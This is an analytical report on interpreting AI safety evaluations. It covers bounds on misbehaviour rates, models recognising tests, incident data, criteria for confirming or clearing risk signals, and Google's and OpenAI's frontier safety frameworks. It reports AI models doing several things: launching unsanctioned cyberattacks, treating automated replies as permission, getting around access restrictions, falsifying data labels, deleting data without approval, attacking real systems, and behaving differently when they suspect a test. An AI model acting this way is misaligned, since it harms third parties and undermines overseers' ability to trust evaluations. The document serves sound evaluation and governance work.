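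AISI tested whether AI models would attack outside software projects during a simulated cybersecurity exercise. In a post of 28 September, it concluded that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for Sol and none for the older GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

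| | OpenAI's honeypot test | AISI's simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned task | The hardest problems in a hacking benchmark | Difficult hacking challenges on which earlier attempts had failed |
| Off-limits target | Two planted services in the test's own infrastructure | Outside software projects that seemed reachable over the internet |
| Boundary | Left for the model to infer | Unclear in one version, explicit in another |
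| Environment | A simulated version of the benchmark environment | Other AI models simulated the responses to every action |
| Safeguards | Cyber safeguards not blocking anything | Cyber classifiers off |
| What the testers counted | Substantial attacks, successful or not | Completed attacks |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | 6.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | 29.2% |

Both results can be correct. The tests present different targets, and a model that leaves the test equipment alone may still attack outside software. AISI's simulation counts completed attacks, which require skill as well as the tendency to attack, so some of the gap between Astra and Sol may come from Astra being more capable. OpenAI's measure counts attempts, which depend less on skill. That makes it the cleaner test of propensity, though only for two planted targets.

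Small changes in the instructions had a large effect on how often Astra attacked. In AISI's first results, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra attacked in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention whether internet access was in bounds. When AISI explicitly ruled it out, Astra attacked in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). The 29.2% figure came later and may reflect a different version of the test or a different way of counting, so the rise from 12% isn't evidence that Astra got worse.

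It is also somewhat unclear which actions count as unrequested, because Astra often asked for permission before acting and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. A careful agent should ask, but asking is no safeguard if the agent takes an automated reply as consent to attack strangers.

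Astra did better in most of OpenAI's other tests. In one, models ran into warnings and access restrictions during office work, and Astra tried to get around them in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. It would be wrong to dismiss this improvement because of one bad result elsewhere, but worse to discount AISI's finding because of the zero in the honeypot test, since a model can behave well in one situation and badly in another. OpenAI itself writes that the zero does not establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real-world settings. AISI's result confirms that Astra sometimes makes unrequested attacks in a simulation with its classifiers off, and is a watch signal for attacks in ordinary use.

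### How much a clean result rules out

Even in the conditions tested, finding nothing doesn't mean that the rate is zero. Suppose a model misbehaves with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no misbehaviour in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

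If a model misbehaves in none of n independent test runs, the 95% upper bound on its rate of misbehaviour is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. With 100 clean runs, the upper bound is about 3%. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time would still pass all 100 runs about one time in 20.

| Runs with no misbehaviour | Upper bound on the rate | Events in a million uses at that rate |
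|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

After a hundred test runs without a failure, a developer still can't rule out 30,000 failures in a million uses. The true number may well be far lower, even zero, but a hundred runs are too few to show that. If each failure could be severe, the developer would need millions of runs to get much reassurance from testing alone.

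OpenAI doesn't state how many runs produced the zero attack rate on the honeypot test, but it reports that Astra arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases on the same test. A figure that small requires at least 400 cases, so the upper bound on the attack rate is probably no higher than about 0.75%, or 7,500 attacks in a million such situations. That is still a large improvement on 55.4%.

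A test's upper bound on how often a model misbehaves applies only to the conditions tested. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task on the welfare of AI models. When the instructions explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, Astra falsified no labels in 20,000 runs, which puts the upper bound at 0.015%. Without the explanation, it falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about eleven times that bound.

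Repeating one task a thousand times has the same weakness. If the model's behaviour depends mostly on the task, a thousand repeats amount to little more than one independent trial, however low the calculated bound is. Spreading the runs over many different situations is usually better.

Testers can also miss misbehaviour that did occur. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with Astra in place of the original model, and used an automated monitor to grade the severity of the results. The monitor flagged 34 replies at the second-highest level, which includes deleting data without approval, and none at the highest, which is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. If the monitor catches every case at the highest level, the upper bound on their rate is 55 in a million. If it catches only half of them, the bound doubles.

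### When the model recognises the test

These calculations all assume that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. That assumption is weaker if the model can tell when it is being tested, and running more tests of the same kind won't make it stronger.

In the same card, Apollo reported that Astra's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% at the high setting. Given these rates and the three days it had for testing, Apollo concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way about its alignment.

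Suppose a model behaves well in 1,000 runs but recognises 506 of them as tests. If it would have behaved well in those 506 whatever its usual tendencies, only the other 494 are informative, and the upper bound on its rate of bad behaviour doubles from 0.3% to 0.6%. Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the model writes down every suspicion. A model that recognised every test without mentioning it could pass any number of runs.

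More realistic tests reduce the problem. In OpenAI's replay of real coding tasks, Astra's reasoning mentioned a test in only 9.6% of cases, though that was still more than Sol's 2.8%. OpenAI also asked another model to pick the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It picked the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model mentioned a test, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, compared with 53% fewer overall. Astra's advantage on these tasks therefore doesn't come from cases where the models said they recognised a test, but it might come from cases where they recognised one without saying so.

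A bad test result can also be weaker evidence of danger if the model recognises that it is being tested. Astra often considered that AISI's environment might be simulated, and it sometimes correctly identified inaccuracies in it. AISI's finding would be much less alarming if Astra attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nobody could be hurt, but that isn't safe to assume. AISI cites earlier incidents in which other companies' models wrongly stated that parts of their environment were simulated, then acted against real systems.

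Sol's faults were fairly obvious, which reassured METR that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If a later model had far fewer visible faults, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to avoid detection. Taken too far, this reasoning would make every result bad news. But a model that is really better, rather than just better at hiding its faults, should also behave well where it has no sign of being watched, and testers can look for that.

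### Incidents

An incident outside a simulation removes the doubt about whether the model would do the same to real systems. On 28 July 2026, AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* reports that in 10 of those runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. Most of the actions came from Anthropic's Mythos 5. OpenAI counts 19 events, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol.

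One such event confirms that a behaviour can occur, but not that it is common or would occur in the product people use. AISI had turned on internet access so that the agents could download tools, and had turned off Sol's cyber classifiers to measure the model's underlying ability. Ten runs in 122 is 8%, but a customer using the released version would have a different task and different safeguards.

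For incidents in ordinary use, it is often impossible to estimate even a rough rate. Help Net Security reports that in September 2026 the Australian prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal. Estimating a rate from this incident would require knowing how many agents had worked on similar tasks without breaking into anything.

A lack of incidents is even weaker evidence of safety. Safeguards may have blocked the attempts, victims may not have noticed, or nobody capable may have tried yet. A company can use a year without recorded incidents as evidence of safety only if it also knows how many chances there were for something to go wrong and how likely it was to detect an incident.

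Incidents are also a good source of new tests. AISI based its simulation for Astra on recent cases in which models had attacked real software projects, which makes the simulated result harder to dismiss as artificial. This method finds failures that resemble past ones, but AISI describes spotting failures that no earlier model has shown as an "urgent and open technical question".

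## Criteria for confirming, keeping or clearing a signal

When a test or incident produces a surprising result, someone has to decide whether to open a watch signal, and later whether to confirm the risk, keep the signal open or clear it. Drug regulators and weather forecasters make similar decisions under written rules.

### Suspected side effects of medicines

Trials before a medicine goes on sale are usually too small to reveal its rarest side effects. Once it is in use, doctors and patients report suspected reactions, and in the European Union these reports go into the EudraVigilance database. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX* (2017) explains how regulators work through them. It defines a "signal" as information suggesting that a medicine may have an effect nobody had linked to it, or that a known effect has changed, for example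 by becoming more frequent. The new or changed effect must be likely enough to justify checking.

Staff first look for signals by reading individual reports and using statistics to pick out reactions that people report unusually often with one drug. They don't have to pursue every statistical flag, and they may pursue a reaction that the statistics missed.

When drug safety reviewers validate a signal, they check whether the evidence justifies further analysis. They remove duplicate reports and count the cases that support a causal link. A report of a rash is stronger evidence if the rash began soon after the first dose, faded when the patient stopped the drug and returned when the patient took it again, with no other illness to explain it. The evidence for a causal link is also stronger if reactions are more common at higher doses, or if there is a plausible biological mechanism.

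A national authority or an appointed expert then has 30 days to decide whether to "confirm" the signal, which means passing it to the agency's safety committee. The agency stresses that confirmation does not imply that the medicine causes the reaction. Under the two tiers, a confirmed signal would still be a watch signal, though one that a second reviewer has agreed to investigate.

During assessment, the committee sets a priority and reviews all the available evidence. Companies normally have two months to send data, and the committee has another two to assess it, with further rounds if necessary. The committee's recommendation may be a new warning, another study, or only routine monitoring. Regulators can act before the assessment ends if patients need protection sooner.

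A regulator can review many weak signals if it can dismiss most of them early. The agency reviewed 1,254 potential signals in 2024, according to figures relayed by Japan's National Institute of Health Sciences (NIHS). The committee assessed 71 signals, 39 validated by the agency and 32 by member states, so only about 3% of the agency's own potential signals reached the committee. Of the 71 assessed, 32 led to changes in the product information and 14 to a recommendation of routine monitoring.

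The European Medicines Agency scheduled an update to the guideline for the second quarter of 2026, following changes to what companies must do (*Questions and Answers on Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1466*, 2026).

The two tiers most closely match the terms "identified risk" and "potential risk" in the European Medicines Agency's 2024 glossary. An identified risk is an unwanted event with adequate evidence of an association with the medicine. For a potential risk, there is some basis for suspecting an association, but nobody has confirmed it. For example, a toxic effect in animals is a potential risk if clinical studies have neither observed nor resolved it, and so is a reaction known from other drugs of the same class. Either could become an identified risk if a well-designed trial found a large enough difference between patients who took the drug and those who didn't.

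The glossary also has a label for "missing information", meaning gaps in knowledge that could matter to patients. AI developers could use a similar label. If nobody has tested a model's skill in chemistry, the model has no watch signal in chemistry, and a reader could easily think it was tested and no problem was found.

The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Regulators learn about a drug's side effects largely from patients who have already had them, but waiting for harm is not an acceptable way to learn about engineered epidemics. A drug also stays chemically the same for decades, while a developer may replace an AI model before a four-month assessment ends. An AI model may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, which a drug cannot do. The committee that assesses a medicine is independent of the company selling it and can demand the company's data, whereas AI developers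 mostly judge their own results.

### Watches and warnings for winter storms

The US National Weather Service, in its *WFO Winter Weather Products Specification* (2024), tells local offices to issue a winter storm watch when they are at least 50% confident that a storm will meet the local criteria for a warning, but its occurrence, location or timing is still uncertain. They should issue the warning at 80% confidence or more. The criteria are physical conditions; a blizzard warning, for example, requires winds or frequent gusts of at least 35 miles an hour, with snow that often cuts visibility below a quarter of a mile for three hours or longer.

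These levels imply how many false alarms the service is willing to accept. If forecasters' confidence is accurate, half of the watches issued at exactly 50% confidence will be false alarms, as will a fifth of the warnings issued at exactly 80%. The actual rates should be lower, because forecasters are often more confident than the minimum, but overconfidence would raise them. The directive calls for as much lead time as possible but includes a caution that too many false alarms would make watches less effective. These aims conflict because earlier forecasts are usually less certain.

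A 50% threshold would be too high for opening an AI watch signal. The positive screening test in the earlier worked example left a 33% chance of a dangerous biological capability, which would not have qualified. The weather service has good reason to use a high threshold, because it asks a whole region to change its plans when it issues a watch. A developer can open a watch signal about an AI model at a much lower probability, because the signal may only require a few specialists to run another test.

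Forecasters find out within days whether a predicted storm came, and over many winters they can learn whether storms they give an 80% chance occur about 80% of the time. A developer may never find out whether a model it thought 50% likely to be dangerous was. A winter storm watch ends when the weather passes, while an AI watch signal stays open until somebody resolves it. A storm warning also has no effect on the storm, but a warning about a model can lead to safeguards that may prevent the harm, making a correct warning look like a false alarm.

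### Six criteria for confirming a risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adapted methods from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. Two of the criteria below come from that paper, and OpenAI's framework already requires strong elicitation. The other three extend the European Medicines Agency's factors to AI. Neither these three criteria nor the division between capabilities and propensities is an established standard.

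| Criterion | Origin | To confirm a capability | To confirm a propensity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the test are excluded | Extended from medicine | Required | Required |
| The result bears on a named step of a threat model | Campos and colleagues | Required | Required |
| It exceeds a line fixed beforehand, allowing for uncertainty | Campos and colleagues for the line | Required | Required |
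| The result is repeated | Extended from medicine | Required if luck could explain it | Required |
| Elicitation and conditions are realistic | OpenAI for elicitation | Required for anything that made the task easier | Required |
| Evidence of a different kind agrees | Extended from medicine | Required if the test is indirect | Required if the test is indirect |

Nobody can exclude every possible error in a test, so the criterion should be that testers have listed and checked the explanations a reasonable critic would raise, such as leaked answers, a faulty scoring program or hints from a human. A flawed test can still produce useful evidence. The router in AISI's cyber range was faulty, but the runs still confirmed what the models could do from a favourable starting position.

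Under the threat-model criterion, a test result counts only if it is relevant to a specific path to harm, however frightening its subject. Campos and colleagues ask developers to break each path into separate, measurable steps. One step might be a criminal group using a language model to find flaws in software. A result showing that the model can find such flaws is relevant to that path, but a high score on a general computing exam may not be.

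Threat models can be incomplete, however. Campos and colleagues give the example of a model that can take in very long documents. An assessor might assume that it adds to biological risk only through what it learned in training, and overlook that it could become helpful by reading material during use. If a result fits no existing step in the threat model, the developer should open a watch signal and revise the threat model rather than discard the result. It can't confirm the risk until it can say which path the result belongs to.

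Setting the threshold before testing prevents a developer from deciding, after seeing a high score, that only a higher one would be worrying. Campos and colleagues derive the threshold from a stated risk tolerance, such as no more than a 10% chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Experts then estimate which test results would imply that much risk. For instance, they might identify the hacking tasks a model would have to complete to raise a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company by 10 percentage points. A score on those tasks then indicates real-world risk, though its accuracy depends on the experts' estimates. If the estimates prove poor, the developer can change the threshold for later models but should still report the current result against the old one.

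Results near the threshold need a rule for uncertainty. The weather service uses the middle of the forecast range. Where the local criterion is 6 inches of snow, a forecast of 4 to 8 inches leads to a warning and one of 3 to 6 inches does not, even though 6 inches is still possible. This is practical for an office that must either warn or not. A developer with two tiers can leave the question open, so it can use the whole range. It should confirm a signal only if the whole range is above the threshold, clear it only if the whole range is below, and keep it open if the range includes the threshold.

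The novice trial by Hong and colleagues estimated a gain of 1.42 times, with an upper limit of 2.62. Suppose a developer had decided in advance that a doubling would be dangerous. It would clear the signal under the midpoint rule, because the estimate is below 2. It would keep the signal open under the range rule, which is the better decision because the trial didn't exclude a doubling.

Capability evaluations give only lower bounds, as Caputo and colleagues note, so a success counts even if the testers made little effort. The main question is whether the test was easier than the real task, for instance because nobody was defending the network. Propensity evaluations have stricter requirements. Their conditions have to resemble those in which people will use the model, because almost any change in the situation could make a behaviour more or less common.

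Agreement between different kinds of evidence protects against a flaw that two similar tests share. One of the agency's examples of an identified risk is a reaction shown in laboratory or animal studies and then confirmed by clinical data. An AI developer might combine a written test with a trial of people doing practical work. Requiring a second kind of evidence is reasonable when a test is indirect, such as a written exam that stands in for laboratory skill. Requiring it every time would be a mistake, because a questionnaire about browser security adds nothing if a model has already produced a working attack on a well-protected browser.

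A company that dislikes a result could use any of the six criteria as an excuse not to confirm it. To limit this, the company should name the criterion that the result fails and the test that would settle whether the result meets it. If the company can't name both, it has no good reason to withhold confirmation.

### Whether severity should lower the standard

Demanding as much proof for an engineered epidemic as for a wave of stolen passwords may seem reckless. The National Weather Service, for instance, lets its offices issue an alert at a lower probability, or for less snow, if the consequences will be unusually bad, as with a small snowfall near rush hour.

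Lowering the standard of proof for worse harms makes sense for weather warnings because they both describe the forecast and prompt people to act. Forecasters who want drivers off the road may have to issue a warning early. An AI developer can apply full safeguards to a watch signal before confirming it, so it doesn't need a lower standard. If it used one anyway, "confirmed" might mean 95% likely for stolen passwords and 20% likely for an epidemic.

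Both agencies also rate severity separately from certainty. The European Medicines Agency calls a risk "important" if it could change the balance of a medicine's benefits and risks or affect public health. It uses the word for both identified and potential risks, so an important potential risk is serious but unproven. The weather service issues "advisories" for less dangerous conditions than warnings, but requires the same 80% confidence for both.

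Severity should affect the decision to open a signal. When the European Medicines Agency validates a signal, it considers how serious the reaction is. Later, it decides how quickly to proceed based partly on whether the reaction is reversible and how many patients are exposed. Likewise, a developer should be willing to investigate weaker evidence when the possible harm is worse.

Severity also affects where the threshold for a capability should be. Suppose a developer will tolerate an expected 10 deaths a year from each of two scenarios. One would kill 100 people, so the developer can tolerate a 10% annual chance of it. The other would kill 10,000, so the tolerable chance is only 0.1%. A much weaker ability might raise the risk of the second scenario above its limit, so the developer should set that threshold lower. It should still require the same confidence that the model has crossed the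 threshold, because the severity of a scenario doesn't make the evidence of the ability any stronger.

### One demonstration or a rate

One working attack on an unknown flaw proves that a model can write such an attack, even if it failed many times before or afterwards. But one example doesn't establish a tendency, which is a claim about how often something happens.

The demonstration has to be sound, which means that other people can check the product, the records show that the model did the work, and luck is an implausible explanation. A guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is right a quarter of the time, but ten correct guesses in a row would happen about once in a million attempts. A complicated attack that works on a fresh computer involves too many correct choices for luck to be a plausible explanation, so testers can repeat the check on the product without waiting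 for the model to succeed again.

Some threat models also require reliability. Suppose a model succeeds once in 20 independent attempts. An attacker who can try 100 times and see which attempt worked has a 99.4% chance of at least one success. If the first failure would alert the victim or use up a scarce material, the attacker's chance is only 5%. The developer should decide beforehand which situation the threat model describes. One sound demonstration is usually enough if the attacker can keep trying. If the attacker has only one chance, the threshold should be a success rate, and one demonstration doesn't show that the model has reached it.

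A claim about a propensity always needs a rate, and the number of runs matters as much as the rate. In both cases below, the model misbehaved in 0.2% of runs.

| Result | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 1 event in 500 runs | About 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90 |
| 20 events in 10,000 runs | About 1 in 800 to 1 in 320 |

If the developer had set its line at 1 in 10,000, the larger test would confirm the propensity, because the whole interval is above the line, but the smaller test would leave the signal open. If the line were 1 in 100,000, which might be reasonable for a model that will face the same situation millions of times, the single event in 500 runs would be enough to confirm the propensity. A single event can help to confirm a propensity if the testers know how many runs there were and the line is low enough.

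The rate must also be reported with the conditions under which it was measured. Averaging Astra's attack rates of 12% and 0.4% under AISI's two sets of instructions would give about 6%, which describes neither situation. It is better to confirm the propensity for the condition in which the evidence meets the standard and keep a signal open for important conditions that remain untested.

### Opening and clearing a signal

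The standard for opening a signal should be low. It is enough to have a record that others can inspect, that suggests a possible path to severe harm, and that adds to what the developer already knows. For a forecast about a future model, the record would be the data and reasoning behind the prediction. Replication and other kinds of supporting evidence are not required at this stage, because opening a signal is meant to prompt that work.

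One qualified reviewer should be able to open a signal even if others disagree. Similarly, in the EU's medicines network, a signal that concerns several national authorities or appointed experts goes to the committee if any one of them confirms it. People outside the company should also be able to raise signals, and Campos and colleagues want developers to promise not to suppress what independent testers find. They suggest examining findings in stages, with more thorough review as a problem proves significant. This keeps the workload manageable when the standard for opening a signal is low.

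If reviewers decline to open a signal, they should write down why. European regulators have to give a reason when they don't confirm one, and their guideline lists examples of acceptable reasons, such as an earlier review of the same issue with no substantial new evidence since. For AI, that reason would be valid only if the earlier review covered the same model or an equally capable one.

Clearing a signal should be harder than opening it. A developer has good grounds to clear one if a test supports another explanation for the result. If testers suspect that leaked answers caused a high score, they should give the model new questions of the same difficulty. A fall to the expected level would support the explanation, but pointing out that leaks are common would not. A developer also has good grounds if measurements put the whole plausible range of the model's ability below the threshold,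 which requires testers to try hard to draw out that ability. In either case, someone who doesn't stand to gain from a quick release should review the decision, and the record should state what new evidence would reopen the signal.

This is stricter than the rule for medicines, where the European Medicines Agency counts a signal as "refuted" if assessors can't establish a causal link at the time. Wrongly closing a signal is less risky there because patients keep taking the drug, doctors keep reporting reactions, and new information can bring the signal back. An AI developer can't count on further warnings before a severe harm. Campos and colleagues propose a still stricter rule for whole categories of risk, under which a developer could leave a known risk out of its assessment only if scientists agree that it is negligible or unlikely to apply to the model.

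A signal stays open, however old it is, until it meets the standard for either confirmation or clearing. A reaction known from one drug can be a potential risk for others in its class, so regulators don't have to assess each new drug from scratch. Similarly, a signal about one model should pass to its successor unless the developer can show that the cause is gone.

### Why a failed repeat is not enough

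Developers may be tempted to clear a signal when they rerun a test and nothing happens. Suppose a model hid an error from its user once in 500 runs, and that its true rate is exactly 1 in 500. The chance that another 500 runs will show nothing is

(1 − 1/500)⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

A repeat of the same size would miss the behaviour more than a third of the time. The testers would need about 1,500 runs to reduce the chance of missing it to 5%. Even this may be too few, since testers tend to notice a rare behaviour when it happens to appear early, which makes it look more common than it is.

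If the 1,500 new runs produce no further events and the conditions were the same, the testers can combine them with the original 500. One event in 2,000 runs gives an interval from about 1 in 80,000 to 1 in 360. The likely rate is lower than before, but if the threshold is 1 in 10,000, the interval still includes it and the signal stays open.

The conditions may also have changed without anyone noticing. The developer may have updated the model, a website it consulted may have changed, or the model may have recognised the rerun as a test. Testers should start from the complete record of the original run and reproduce it as closely as they can. If the record is incomplete and the behaviour doesn't recur, the rerun shows only that the behaviour didn't appear in the conditions they rebuilt.

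A failed repeat has even less effect on a sound demonstration of a capability. Ten later failures would show that the model is unreliable, but the attack it wrote would still work. Repeats can overturn the result only if they help show that the demonstration was unsound, for instance because a tester had supplied the difficult part.

### Three signals sorted

The following three signals are invented, but each resembles a result that developers might plausibly see.

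| Signal | Tier | What is missing | Next test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's score on a biology benchmark jumps far above its predecessor's | Watch signal | Proof that the score is genuine, and that the skill works in a laboratory | New, unpublished questions of equal difficulty, then practical work on a harmless substitute |
| A log shows a model deceiving its user once, and nobody has seen it happen again | Watch signal | A rate under stated conditions | A check of the full log, then many reruns of the same situation and variations on it |
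| A model repeatedly guides people through a dangerous task while experts supervise | Confirmed for expert users if the experts only watched and this was the step they lacked; watch signal for novices | For novices, evidence that they could succeed without expert help | A comparison of novices with and without the model, on a harmless substitute |

The benchmark score would be stronger evidence if experts had tied the benchmark to a level of risk beforehand, as Campos and colleagues recommend. The benchmark would still test laboratory work only indirectly, so the developer would need another kind of evidence before confirming the risk. If the model's score fell to the previous model's level on the new questions, the developer could attribute the jump to leaked answers and clear the signal, as long as no other evidence pointed to the same ability.

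For the deceptive log, testers should first read what came before the deception. If the user asked the model to play a character who lies, the log is weak evidence of how the model behaves otherwise. If not, the developer needs to know how many comparable conversations took place. Logs from ordinary use often lack that number, and without it nobody can calculate even a wide interval for the rate of deception. Testers can get a count by rerunning the conversation, though the model may behave better if the reruns look like a test.

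The supervised task is the hardest to classify because "supervision" can mean very different things. An expert who stands by only to prevent an accident contributes nothing to the result. If the expert corrects a wrong quantity or suggests another attempt, the success is partly the expert's, even if it is repeated ten times. The testers should note every intervention in the recordings. If any of the interventions helped, the testers should run the task again with experts who may speak only to stop something dangerous.

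If the model still succeeds, the developer can confirm the risk for a threat model in which a trained biologist lacks only this one skill. It can't yet confirm the risk for a novice working alone, because the people who received the guidance may have had training. Settling this requires a larger trial than the one by Hong and colleagues, which would probably have missed a doubling in the odds of success. The signal for novices could therefore stay open for many months after the developer has confirmed the risk for trained biologists.

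## How AI developers' safety frameworks draw the line

Developers sort real signals under their own written frameworks. None of these frameworks uses the tiers "confirmed risk" and "watch signal", but many have a lower and an upper level. A model may be at the lower level because the evidence about it is weak, the harm it could do is smaller, or it is at an earlier stage toward the upper level. Weak evidence and an early stage can both justify a watch signal, but a smaller harm can't.

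### Google's alert thresholds and tracked levels

Google tests a new frontier model against its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the thresholds for severe harm, before first releasing it outside the company. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if that version's added capabilities undermine the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. Between assessments, a model could reach a CCL without anyone noticing.

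Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each critical capability level (CCL) to catch models that may reach the CCL before the next full assessment. It can base the threshold on test scores, expert opinion or other information. The lower tier marks an earlier stage, so a model between the alert threshold and the CCL counts as a watch signal of the forecast kind.

When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close it is to the CCL and how much risk it poses, consulting outside experts if needed. Google then draws up a response plan, which usually centres on applying safeguards. But if Google judges the risk acceptable and the model still "distant" from the CCL, the plan may include moving the alert threshold.

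This option looks odd because Google's glossary describes alert thresholds as only slightly earlier than the CCLs. If a model has reached an alert threshold but is still far from the CCL, the threshold was in the wrong place. That can happen innocently, for instance when a multiple-choice test is much easier than the work it is meant to represent. If models improve so quickly that the gap below the CCL no longer gives enough warning, Google may also move the threshold earlier or run its tests more often.

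Google sets Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for harm that is significant but not severe, and Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) for severe harm. A model reaches the weapons TCL if it helps people with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks that cause significant harm. The weapons CCL is the same except that the harm is severe. Google's other TCL is for stealth and situational awareness. Cyberattacks and manipulation have CCLs but no TCLs.

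*Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), which Google updated when it added the TCLs, describes TCLs as a way to spot less extreme risks sooner. This description mixes severity with timing. For weapons the two go together, since a model that can help with a severe attack can presumably help with a smaller one and will usually reach the TCL before the CCL. But strong evidence that a model has reached the TCL proves only its potential for the lesser harm. That evidence is a watch signal for severe harm to the extent that the ability described in the TCL is a precursor of the one in the CCL.

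Google assesses the residual risk of any model that reaches a TCL or a CCL. If the model reaches a CCL, Google also makes a safety case, an assessable argument that it has reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level. It recommends a level of security for the model's weights at each CCL. For the weapons, cyberattack and manipulation CCLs, this includes protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. For a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, it recommends exceptional security and stresses that the whole field would have to adopt it.

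None of these rules directly addresses weak evidence. If an assessment indicates that a model has reached no TCL or CCL, Google deems the risk acceptable. The framework has no general rule for a model when testers can't tell whether it has reached a CCL. Such a model would probably have already reached the alert threshold, so it would have a response plan, but Google decides what the plan contains.

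### OpenAI's High and Critical thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability thresholds, both concerning severe harm. A High capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and a Critical capability opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carries out the full production cycle of a biological threat without human intervention |
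| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and use of relevant flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems unaided, or plans and executes new kinds of attack from a broad goal |
| AI self-improvement | Has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Works as a superhuman research scientist, or produces a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months |

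OpenAI must have effective safeguards in place before it releases a model rated High, and must protect the model with security controls during development. A model rated Critical needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

In these frameworks, the lower tier describes a lesser ability, and the evidence for that ability can be very strong. For example, proof that a model helps novices make known biological weapons confirms that risk. It is also a reason to check whether the model could help an expert create a new weapon.

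OpenAI's definition of the Critical level for self-improvement can delay a finding that a model has reached it. One indicator is a fivefold speed-up in research, which OpenAI calls a "lagging indicator" because it has to be measured for several months, and research is already running at that speed during those months. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research scientist, which should give earlier warning but is harder to recognise.

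OpenAI also starts work on safeguards when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, before any formal decision. This serves much the same purpose as Google's alert threshold, though OpenAI doesn't specify how likely the crossing must be.

### Tracked and Research Categories

The framework has a second division, between Tracked Categories and Research Categories, which sorts whole fields of ability rather than models. OpenAI tracks a field if the risk from it meets five criteria:

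1. Plausible: OpenAI can identify a chain of causes leading from the capability to severe harm.
2. Measurable: it can build or adopt tests that closely follow the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: there is a plausible threat model in which the harm reaches OpenAI's definition of severe.
4. Net new: nobody could cause the harm at that scale, at that cost or with those resources using the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI.
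5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to stop it from following.

OpenAI tests every covered release in the three Tracked Categories shown in the table. The Research Categories are areas that could contribute to severe harm but don't meet all five criteria. They include long-range autonomy (carrying out a long series of harmful actions without human direction), sandbagging, self-replication and resistance to shutdown, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with mature evaluations, so being in the Research Categories mostly means that the science is less developed.

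A risk must be measurable to have High and Critical thresholds, but OpenAI can't fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. This is one reason it moved the field to the Research Categories, where a model could be dangerous without having a threshold to cross. In this respect, a Research Category resembles the European drug regulators' label for missing information.

OpenAI lists possible responses to a discovery in these fields. If a model sandbags, for example, the company would find a way of testing that overcomes the sandbagging, or assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. If a model could survive and spread by itself, the company would make that field a Tracked Category.

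The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions and that the risk doesn't fit its criteria. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary on the change, replies that society could not deal with the Critical level of persuasion described in the first version, and that a company should track risks long before they become problems. Google, by contrast, added a CCL for harmful manipulation in September 2025, though it calls the level exploratory. The commentary's objection is convincing for the most extreme abilities. Persuasion is hard to measure and may not be ready for thresholds, but OpenAI could have made it a Research Category.

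### A second OpenAI framework and an unfinished rewrite

In May 2026, OpenAI published another document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, mainly to explain how it complies with California and European Union law. It sorts models into three tiers of risk and covers incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, which is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

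The required abilities hardly change, however. Tier 2 for biology repeats the definition of High almost word for word, and Tier 3 repeats Critical. OpenAI has therefore lowered the death threshold by a factor of at least 20 without lowering the ability required. That may be right if the same help to novices could lead to an attack of either size, but OpenAI doesn't make this argument in the document.

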